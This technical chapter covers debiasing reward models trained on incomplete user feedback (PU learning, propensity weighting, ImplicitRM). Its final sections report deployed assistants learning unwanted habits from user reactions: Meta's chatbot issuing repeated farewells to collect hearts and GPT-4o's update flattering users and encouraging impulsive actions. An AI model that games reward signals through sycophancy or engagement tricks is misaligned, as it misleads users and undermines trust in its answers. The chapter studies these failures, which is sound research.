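*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the PU risk to teach a language model to write like a particular person. Its method, C-BPO, treats the person's past texts as thumbs-up and texts by other people as unlabeled. Treating the other texts as thumbs-down would teach the model to avoid anything everyone does, such as summarising a paper accurately in its abstract. C-BPO starts from the BCO loss of the previous section and applies the non-negative correction to the thumbs-down half.

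The five tasks are writing abstracts, reviews, Reddit posts, news headlines and paper titles. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words each output shares with what the person wrote. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, trained on equal numbers of the person's and other people's texts. "Own texts only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the person's history.

| Task | Own texts only | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
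|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| Headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO treated other people's texts as thumbs-down, and did worse on every task than training without those texts. With the correction, the same texts helped. C-BPO also scored slightly higher on all five tasks than CoPE, which trains on pairs of good and bad outputs.

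Ma and colleagues estimated the class prior with an adapted version of Elkan and Noto's estimator. They trained a classifier on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, to separate the person's texts from everyone else's. They then divided its average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts by the person. If the averages were 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate would be 25%. However, the pool of other people's texts contains none by the person, so there is no true share of hidden positives to estimate. They describe the number as a measure of how much the person's preferences overlap with other people's. In their tests, the best value for the prior was higher when they chose similar texts by other people, which fits that interpretation.

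These results show that the correction can help when a negative set contains good examples. The experiment didn't test it on selective ratings, because nobody rated anything, and text can share words with a person's past writing without pleasing them.

### Chest X-ray reports with missing findings

Radiologists' reports resemble a log that records only thumbs-up. A finding in the report is probably present in the image, but a finding that the report omits may be absent or may have seemed unimportant. A model trained to imitate such reports learns to leave findings out. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to re-examine a set of X-rays. Among the findings that at least one of them saw, the original reports had omitted 11% of the cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38%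 of the cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 44% of the cases of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

PU-DPO has a language model edit each generated report into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that doesn't. If the radiologist's report mentions the finding, PU-DPO prefers the version that includes it. If the radiologist's report doesn't mention it, ordinary DPO would prefer the version without it, but PU-DPO treats the case as unlabeled and applies the non-negative PU risk to the DPO loss. Although the data are pairs of answers, the uncertainty about which is better in these unlabeled cases is the same as for a missing thumbs-up.

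In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues started from X-rays with known labels and deleted up to 30% of the positive mentions at random, so SCAR held by construction. They also balanced the data to make the class prior exactly 0.5 and gave PU-DPO that value. Sensitivity is the share of real findings that a model reports, and specificity is the share of absent findings that it leaves out.

| Finding, 30% of mentions deleted | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
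|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | DPO | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Pleural effusion | PU-DPO | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Cardiomegaly | DPO | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Cardiomegaly | PU-DPO | 0.78 | 0.87 |

PU-DPO did about as well as it had with no mentions deleted. Dr-DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences in general, had a sensitivity of only 0.63 for pleural effusion and 0.69 for cardiomegaly. It gives less weight to examples that the model fits poorly, and does not account for how many positives are hidden.

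They also tried wrong class priors, with 20% of the pleural effusion mentions deleted. A prior of 0.4 lowered sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.69, the same as ordinary DPO. A prior of 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. Overall F1 was also better than with the correct prior. The paper's appendix therefore recommends erring on the high side, while its main text calls a low estimate the safe choice. These recommendations reflect different priorities, since a high prior finds more disease and a low one raises fewer false alarms. The prior with the best test score need not be the true one. Here an inflated prior happened to compensate for the model reporting too few findings.

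For real reports, Kobayashi and colleagues obtained the class prior either by best-bin estimation on image embeddings or from 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labeled. Best-bin estimation put the share of hidden positives among unlabeled images at 9% to 17%, depending on the finding and dataset. Training batches were half labeled positives and half unlabeled images, so the prior in the formula had to be the share of positives in the batch. If 10% of the unlabeled images were hidden positives, the prior would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, even for a finding that is rare among patients.

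In 18 comparisons across three models, three findings and two datasets, PU-DPO had a higher F1 score than DPO in 17 and tied in one. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.3 points. These tests used findings that the original reports confirmed or ruled out, so they don't show whether the models recovered findings the reports omitted. The 500 relabelled X-rays test this, but Kobayashi and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish consistent improvements.

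The researchers also used the relabelled X-rays to test SCAR directly, comparing images whose reports mentioned a finding with images whose reports omitted it. The test found no difference for atelectasis or pleural effusion, although there were only 20 omitted effusions to compare. For cardiomegaly the groups did differ (p = 0.016), so radiologists had not omitted enlarged hearts at random. PU-DPO recovered more omitted cases of atelectasis than DPO did, but no more cases of cardiomegaly. The same correction had raised sensitivity by ten points when the researchers deleted mentions of cardiomegaly at random.

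## Correcting a reward model for the chance of being rated

If users rate code more often than prose, a reward model trained on their ratings mostly learns what makes good code. One remedy is to give more weight to ratings that were less likely to appear. The earlier correction for topic used such weights to estimate an average score. The same weights can be used in a reward model's training loss.

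### Inverse-propensity weights

Suppose users see 10,000 answers, half to writing requests and half to coding requests. They rate 2% of the writing answers and 8% of the coding answers, regardless of whether they like the answer. Half the answers in each topic are detailed and half are brief.

| Kind of answer | Shown | Approval | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Weight | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
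| Writing, detailed | 2,500 | 90% | 50 | 45 | 50 | 2,250 |
| Writing, brief | 2,500 | 70% | 50 | 35 | 50 | 1,750 |
| Code, detailed | 2,500 | 40% | 200 | 80 | 12.5 | 1,000 |
| Code, brief | 2,500 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 12.5 | 1,250 |

Users approve of 65% of the detailed answers and 60% of the brief ones. But 125 of the 250 ratings for detailed answers are thumbs-up (50%), compared with 135 of 250 for brief answers (54%). A small reward model that can learn only one effect of length would therefore learn to score brief answers higher.

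Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies the loss on each rating by one divided by its propensity, the chance that the answer gets a rating:

weighted loss = (1/N) · Σ over rated answers of ℓᵢ / pᵢ

Here N is the number of answers shown, ℓᵢ is the reward model's loss on answer i, and pᵢ is the propensity. An answer with a 2% chance of being rated gets a weight of 50 if someone rates it and 0 otherwise, so on average it counts once. The weighted thumbs-up come to 3,250 out of 5,000 for detailed answers and 3,000 out of 5,000 for brief ones, which match the true approval rates. The method can't correct for answers that nobody would ever rate.

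A larger reward model could learn a separate effect of length for each topic, and with enough ratings it would get both right without weights. Weights help more when the log records something that affects whether an answer gets rated but isn't an input to the reward model. For example, reward models are usually given the text but no information about the user. In the earlier example of heavy and light raters, two answers each had 65% approval, but their ratings were 85% and 45% thumbs-up. Weighting the heavy raters' ratings by 10 and the light raters' by 100 brings both answers back to 65%.

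### Answers that users almost never rate

Propensities in chatbot logs can be very small, which makes the weights very large. If users rate half the answers in a log of 100,000 0.1% of the time and the other half 9.9% of the time, the log contains about 5,000 ratings. Of these, 50 have a weight of 1,000 and the other 4,950 have a weight of about 10. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 198, so the 5,000 ratings estimate an average loss only about as precisely as 200 equally weighted ones would.

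*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought inverse-propensity weights to the training of recommender systems. It derives an upper bound on the error of the weighted loss. This bound can grow sharply when propensities are uneven, even if the expected number of ratings stays the same. The paper also shows that the bias from a wrong propensity depends on the ratio of the true value to the estimate. Estimating a propensity as 0.05% when it is really 0.1%, an error of only 0.05 percentage points, doubles an answer's contribution to the loss.

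Self-normalised weighting reduces the random error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. If the rarely rated half got 60 ratings instead of 50, the weights would add up to 110,000. With a loss of 0.6 on every answer, the ordinary formula would give 0.66 and the self-normalised one 0.6. Self-normalising adds a small bias but usually makes evaluations steadier. It doesn't change which reward model has the lowest loss on a given log, because the sum of the weights is the same for every model.

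Another option is clipping, which caps the weights. With a cap of 100 in the same log, the effective sample size rises from about 200 to about 3,000, but the rarely rated half supplies only 9% of the total weight. If the model's average loss is 0.8 on that half and 0.4 on the other, the true average is 0.6, while the clipped, self-normalised estimate is 0.44. Schnabel and colleagues note that overestimating small propensities can help when it reduces random error more than it adds bias. In a reward model trained with clipped weights, the added error falls mainly on rarely rated answers, for which the model already has the least data.

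### Doubly robust training

Doubly robust methods add a second model that predicts the loss on every answer, rated or not. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, give the standard formula, which in the present notation is

loss = (1/N) · Σ over all answers of [ℓ̂ᵢ + Rᵢ · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ) / p̂ᵢ]

where ℓ̂ᵢ is the predicted loss, p̂ᵢ is the estimated propensity, and Rᵢ is 1 for a rated answer and 0 otherwise. The rated answers show how far the predictions are off, and the weights extend that correction to the others.

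Suppose the true average loss on writing answers is 0.5 and the second model predicts 0.6 for each answer. With the correct propensity of 2%, the correction averages −0.1, which brings the result to 0.5. If the second model had predicted 0.5, the correction would average zero even if the propensity were wrong. The result is therefore right if either model is right, which gives the method its name.

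When the predicted loss and the estimated propensity are both wrong, their errors multiply. With a predicted loss of 0.6 and an estimated propensity of 4%, the correction is half as large as it should be and the result is 0.55, which is still better than the prediction alone. But if the team estimates the propensity at 0.4%, the correction is five times as large as it should be and the result is 0.1, much worse than the uncorrected 0.6.

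The method also reduces random error, because the large weights now multiply only the prediction error. The reduction is limited because no model can predict whether a particular user will like an answer that divides opinion. Suppose a reward model correctly gives an answer a 62.5% chance of approval. Its loss is 0.47 if the user approves and 0.98 if not, so the best prediction is the expected loss, 0.66. At low propensities, that prediction cuts the standard error by about 65%.

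### When opinion affects who rates

The examples so far depend on the assumption that opinion doesn't affect rating once topic or user type is known. That assumption fails in the earlier log of 10,000 answers, where users rated 3.2% of the answers they liked and 8% of those they disliked. They rated 4.2% of the writing answers and 5.8% of the code answers, so the weights are about 24 and 17. These propensities are correct for each topic, but weighting by them raises the estimated approval only from 40% to 43%, well short of the true 62.5%.

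Using more features to calculate the propensities doesn't solve this. Even if the propensity depends on the full text of the prompt and answer, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for the same answer get the same weight. The correct but unwelcome answer in an earlier example got 7 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down per 1,000 showings, and multiplying both counts by the same number leaves it at 23% positive. A flexible reward model learns each answer's share of positive ratings, with or without weights. Doubly robust training has the same problem, because its second model is also trained on ratings from users who chose to rate.

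The right weight depends on the opinion and is 1/s₊ for a thumbs-up and 1/s₋ for a thumbs-down. For the correct answer, the weights are 100 and 12.5, so its 7 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down become 700 and 300. For the flattering answer, they are 20 and 33.3, so its 30 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down become 600 and 400. The correct answer is now ahead, with 70% approval against 60%, but this calculation needs the reporting rates, which the log doesn't contain.

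### Evidence from recommender systems

Schnabel and colleagues tested both kinds of propensity. For their simulation, they filled in every missing score in a set of film ratings, so that they had a true score for each one, and then revealed about 5% of the scores. Four- and five-star ratings were the most likely to be revealed, and each star below four divided that chance by four.

They then compared two flawed sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other did the same to an equal number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Averaging over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because the misjudged one-star films rarely appeared among those ratings. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places. In this experiment the researchers knew the propensities, which depended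 on the users' hidden opinions.

On real data, the researchers had to estimate the chance of a rating at each score. For the LaunchCast song ratings, they used 5% of the randomly assigned ratings to estimate how common each score was among all songs, then compared this with how common it was among the volunteered ratings. For thumbs ratings, the same calculation gives s₊ = u/q and s₋ = d/(1 − q), as in the earlier section on random requests. On the remaining random ratings, weighting reduced the trained model's mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989.

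Their other dataset came from 290 online workers who browsed a simulated shop for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 chosen at random. The propensities came only from recorded features, such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour. Weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093. This gain was smaller, but the datasets differ in too many ways to say why. Recorded features are probably better suited to estimating propensities here than for thumbs ratings, because the workers had to rate 24 coats, so annoyance or delight had less influence on whether they rated at all.

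Schnabel and colleagues also found that weighting never did worse than the plain average in their simulations, even with poor propensity estimates. They made the estimates worse by shrinking the random sample, but kept the correct assumption that the chance of a rating depended only on the score. The result is reassuring about sampling noise, but it doesn't cover the case where angry users rate flattering and blunt answers at different rates.

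### CausalRM and mistaken ratings

In *CausalRM* (March 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues applied propensity weights to reward models for language models. They train on clicks, copies and upvotes. Some of this feedback doesn't match what the user thinks, and users are more likely to react to responses they feel strongly about. To correct for both problems, CausalRM combines a loss that allows for mistaken feedback with weights based on the chance that a user gives feedback on a particular response.

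Li and colleagues, who share three authors with CausalRM, had earlier combined the same two corrections for recommender systems. Suppose 10% of pleased raters press thumbs-down by mistake and 5% of displeased raters press thumbs-up. If ℓ₊ is the loss when the user approves and ℓ₋ the loss when the user disapproves, their method uses

after a thumbs-up: (0.95 · ℓ₊ − 0.10 · ℓ₋) / 0.85

after a thumbs-down: (0.90 · ℓ₋ − 0.05 · ℓ₊) / 0.85

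A pleased rater produces the first of these 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so the ℓ₋ terms cancel and the average is exactly ℓ₊. The same cancellation works for displeased raters.

To estimate the error rates, Li and colleagues assume that some cases please everyone and others please nobody. The highest thumbs-up rate would then be 90% and the lowest 5%, which gives error rates of 10% for pleased users and 5% for displeased ones. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy with thousands of ratings, but it may not be for chatbots, because tastes differ. If the best answer pleased 95% of users, its thumbs-up rate would be about 86%, and the method would estimate the error rate for pleased users at 14% instead of 10%.

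As described above, a propensity weight attached to a response is the same for users who like the response and users who dislike it, so it can't correct the ratings if those who dislike it are more likely to rate.

CausalRM's reported gains include 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether a model stays safe. If these are relative gains in a score with a maximum of 100%, the baseline on WildGuardMix must have scored 67% or lower. In the tests of ImplicitRM described next, the simplest method scored 77% and 81% on WildGuardMix, so the percentage gains in the two papers aren't comparable.

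### How ImplicitRM divides up the unrated answers

ImplicitRM addresses a harder case, in which the log records only a positive action such as copying. Wang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It sorts answers into the four groups described earlier, using one network to estimate a, the chance of liking, and another to estimate t, the chance of acting.

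A copied answer belongs to the "liked, active" group. ImplicitRM divides each uncopied answer among the other three groups. The table shows the calculation for an answer with a = 0.6 and t = 0.4.

| Group | Formula | Value | Share of the uncopied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked, active | (1 − a) · t | 0.16 | 21% |
| Liked, passive | a · (1 − t) | 0.36 | 47% |
| Disliked, passive | (1 − a) · (1 − t) | 0.24 | 32% |

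The liking network then trains on this answer as 47% liked and 53% disliked, and the acting network trains on it as 21% active and 79% passive. After each update, ImplicitRM recalculates these shares and trains both networks on the new ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets, using helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and harm severity from PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of scores at the median into liked and disliked, and simulated the copying. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's predictions explain. A model with an R² of zero does no better than always predicting the average.

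| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (silence counts as dislike) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Non-negative PU risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM, no hidden likes | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
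| ImplicitRM, acting network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although other methods had a smaller mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The weighting methods were at a disadvantage because they need explicit ratings, so Wang and colleagues had them treat a missing rating as a dislike. Even so, the stabilised version, a later refinement from recommender research, did much better than the basic ones.

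The "no hidden likes" row is puzzling. This version sets the "liked, passive" share to zero and rescales the others, so every copied answer counts as fully liked and every uncopied one as fully disliked, exactly as in the naive loss. The acting network can't affect the result, because it shares only a frozen language model with the liking network. Yet R² on UltraFeedback is 0.446, compared with 0.146 for the naive method. Something other than the stated loss must explain the difference, perhaps tuning or the rule for when to stop training. On each dataset, this difference is more than half of ImplicitRM's total gain over the naive method.

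Freezing the acting network lowers the score, which Wang and colleagues interpret as evidence that the chance of acting varies between answers. But freezing the network at the wrong overall level would lower the score even if every liked answer had the same chance of being copied.

### Liking and acting are interchangeable

As explained earlier, ImplicitRM's unbiasedness theorem assumes that the estimated group shares are already correct, but a log of copies determines only the product a · t. If the two networks swapped outputs, every prediction about copying would stay the same. Suppose users copy a share c of some kind of answer. Leaving aside a small smoothing constant, a full update multiplies both 1 − a and 1 − t by

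(1 − c) / (1 − a · t)

so the ratio of 1 − a to 1 − t never changes. The starting values therefore determine where the process ends. The table shows the results when users copy 30% of the answers.

| Starting chance of liking | Starting chance of acting | Final chance of liking | Final chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 64% | 47% |
| 40% | 60% | 47% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 55% |

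All three results fit the log perfectly. ImplicitRM takes small training steps instead of full updates, which changes the exact end points but not the symmetry. With equal starting values, both outputs end at the square root of the copying rate.

This can put answers in the wrong order. In the earlier example of interview advice, users approved of the plain answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 60%, but they gave a thumbs-up to the plain answer 1.8% of the time and to the flattering one 3.6%. Starting from equal values, the model would estimate a 13% chance that a user likes the plain answer and a 19% chance that a user likes the flattering one.

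The underlying language model's features don't determine which network should learn about liking, because both networks receive the same features and have the same layout. The smoothing constant also affects both networks in the same way. In the main tests, the language model had already been trained as a reward model, so its features probably track quality well, but the method also worked with general-purpose models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² was 0.755 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.479 for the naive method.

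An asymmetry would have to come from another source, such as the doubtful assumption, discussed earlier, that an answer's wording doesn't affect who rates it. A sample of answers for which users' opinions are known would be better evidence, because it measures liking directly.

### What the simulated copying could test

ImplicitRM can score well without resolving this problem because of how the simulation works. According to the paper's appendix, a simulated user always acts on a liked answer and acts on a disliked one half the time. The 50% rate doesn't affect the log, because users don't copy answers they dislike. The researchers then hide copies at random until a chosen share α of the liked answers remains recorded.

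Every liked answer therefore has the same chance of being recorded, which is the SCAR assumption from the previous section. In the paper's motivating example, by contrast, people copy good factual answers but rarely copy good conversation. In the simulation, answers that users like more are always copied more, so a model can rank answers correctly by their chance of being copied. The liking network and the acting network could each learn that ranking.

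R² also depends on the overall level of the predictions. Suppose half the answers in the data are liked, α is 0.5, and a reward model can perfectly distinguish liked from disliked answers. With naive training, it predicts 50% for every liked answer and 0% for every disliked one. Its R² is only 0.5 despite the perfect ranking, and doubling its predictions would raise R² to 1.

In this idealised case, the naive R² would rise from −0.62 at α = 0.1 to 0.98 at α = 0.9. The real sweep follows a similar pattern, with ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method on UltraFeedback shrinking from about 0.65 at α = 0.1 to 0.10 at α = 0.9. Wang and colleagues note that ImplicitRM stayed ahead at every setting. But the sweep changes only how many liked answers are recorded, not which ones, so it doesn't test selective reporting.

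The safety test results are harder to explain by a change of scale. Wang and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two chat models with a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales the differences in their rewards, so multiplying every reward by a constant would have almost no effect. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classed as safe.

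| Chat model | Test | Naive | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | HarmBench | 84% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | StrongReject | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | WildGuardMix | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | HarmBench | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | StrongReject | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | WildGuardMix | 81% | 87% | 90% |

These gains are consistent, but they depend on simulated users who copy only the safer answers, and real users may not behave that way. In the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people trying to get a model to break its rules. The judge is also told to count any refusal as safe, and the three tests don't measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests more often.

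The true labels contain some errors too, but probably not enough to matter much. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector on the three datasets and flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels.

A more demanding simulation would make some liked answers much easier to copy than others, for reasons unrelated to quality. A better test still would use records of what users copy in a real product and compare the model's estimates with ratings requested on randomly chosen answers.

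### Adding a few trusted labels

Wang and colleagues name two limitations. They developed a new loss but no specialised network design, and they assumed that copying always means approval, although users sometimes misclick. They don't list the interchangeability of liking and acting among them, but a later paper by some of the same researchers addresses a closely related problem.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) study ratings that are sometimes wrong, with error rates that vary from answer to answer. They state that these rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so they add a small set of trusted labels. They train a network to estimate the two error rates for each answer, adjusting it until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ones, both in how many are positive and in which kinds of answer they belong to. They then train a reward model with the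 same type of corrected loss that Li and colleagues use.

Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels and corrupted the rest. On UltraFeedback, R² was 0.383 without correction, 0.458 for the best method without trusted labels, and 0.483 for CleanRM. Using one error rate for all answers gave an R² of only 0.423. Adding more trusted labels helped most when the ratings were noisiest.

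Every answer in these tests had a rating, so CleanRM doesn't directly address users who stay silent. But a log of copies fits the same framework if silence counts as a negative rating that is often wrong. If users copy 3.2% of the answers they like, the error rate for liked answers is 96.8%, and the corrected loss for a copied answer becomes

31.25 · ℓ₊ − 30.25 · ℓ₋

These weights, which Bekker and colleagues derived for positive-unlabeled data, have the same large random errors. CleanRM's sensitivity tests covered error rates only up to 20%, so it is unclear how well the method would work at 96.8%. The trusted labels would also have to cover answers that users normally don't rate, and a team could collect those labels by requesting ratings at random.

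## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described training an assistant on real users' reactions. In all three cases, the assistant picked up habits its developers didn't want. This can happen when users don't rate everything they approve of, or when they approve of things an assistant shouldn't do. If a habit would have appeared even if every user had rated every answer, no correction for who rates could have prevented it.

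### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples, counting every message without a heart as a negative and oversampling messages with hearts to make up 10% of the data. On later conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

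The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
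| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so the gains amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 7 to 187, but it was calculated as if every prompt were independent. Because one user can supply many prompts, the true interval is probably wider. The smaller gain could therefore be noise, though the larger one is much less likely to be.

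Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. If the scores are log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 means that, under the helpfulness model, a typical baseline answer has about a 56% chance of being preferred to a typical aggressive one.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length barely changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

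### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the aggressive version sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

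Higher approval alone probably can't explain the doubled heart rate for farewells. The chance of a heart is q · s₊. If users approve of 62.5% of all messages, as in the running example, their approval of farewells can be at most 1.6 times the average, so the reporting rate for farewells must be at least 1.25 times the average. More generally, if users approve of over half of all messages, approval can't double, so some of the increase in hearts must come from when users choose to react.

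If every user had rated every answer, someone who said hello and got a goodbye would probably have pressed thumbs-down, so complete ratings would have prevented most of these misplaced goodbyes. Some might have remained, because conversations that reach a farewell have often gone well, and a reward model could give farewells higher scores because the users were already in a good mood.

The farewells explain little of the 28% gain. About 2.1% of responses gained a "bye", and even if that doubled each one's chance of getting a heart, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. Shorter conversations could explain more of the gain, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. If 1,000 conversations of ten prompts each produce ten hearts, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot asks fewer questions and conversations shrink to eight prompts, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.125%, a 25% increase. Comparing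 hearts per user would show whether this happened.

The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Removing these examples with a simple safety filter barely helped, so Meta kept them and relied on the separate safety reward. Collecting ratings from every user probably wouldn't have solved this problem, since many people would press thumbs-down when their harmful requests were refused. It would have helped with users who accept a refusal as reasonable but see no reason to give it a heart.

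The lack of paired answers seems to have mattered less. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair in a public comparison dataset, and the resulting reward model's accuracy fell by only about 3%. As in the earlier tests on split pairs, though, users did not choose what to rate.

### What the heart model predicts

Han and colleagues make two arguments for using hearts as a measure of satisfaction. The first is that the reward model predicts how users respond to a live chatbot. They used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts when those versions went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

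This shows that the model can predict hearts, but not that hearts track approval. A version that said goodbye more often would get higher scores and more hearts even if users liked it no better. Meta also hadn't trained those ten versions to earn hearts, and a correlation among ordinary versions can break down once training targets the score. Here the prediction held up fairly well. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The aggressive version's farewells didn't weaken the agreement, because the score predicted hearts and the live test counted them.

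Han and colleagues' second argument is about retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, which would raise a 30% chance of staying to 31.6%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot that day, but people who give hearts may simply be more enthusiastic. It compares different users, so it doesn't show that training a chatbot to collect more hearts would make anyone stay. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

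### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added thumbs ratings as a reward signal. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the thumbs signal and changes involving memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the contribution of each change.

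The model did well in OpenAI's tests before release, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which couldn't expose a fault in training on thumbs ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily to this version than to the alternatives. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who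 examined the update afterwards found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Complete ratings probably wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI could see which users in the trial returned, including those who never rated a response, so a few eager raters can't account for the whole result. But users can return without approving of the responses, and OpenAI hasn't published the reporting rates that would show whether users who liked flattery also rated more often. The people who complained publicly were also self-selected, so their complaints don't show what most users thought.

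OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when trial results look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change would help only if the long-term measure tracked something other than whether users came back, since the flattering version did well on that too.

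### When everyone rates

Experiments in which every participant gives a rating are better evidence about complete ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The half whose chatbot tended to take their side rated its answers 9% higher in quality than the other half rated theirs, and were more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

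In the final version, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report similar effects across three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Participants considered the flattering and non-flattering chatbots equally objective, according to Stanford (2026). Even reliable raters can't mark down flattery they don't notice. The participants were US adults discussing personal conflicts, so the results may not apply to requests for code or facts.

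Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose 62% of users approve of a flattering answer and 60% of a blunt one, everyone rates, and the reference model gives the two equally often. A policy trained on the log-odds of approval flatters 52% of the time with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, but 70% of the time with β = 0.1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove the general result for prompts that contain a false belief in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). With light training, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy.

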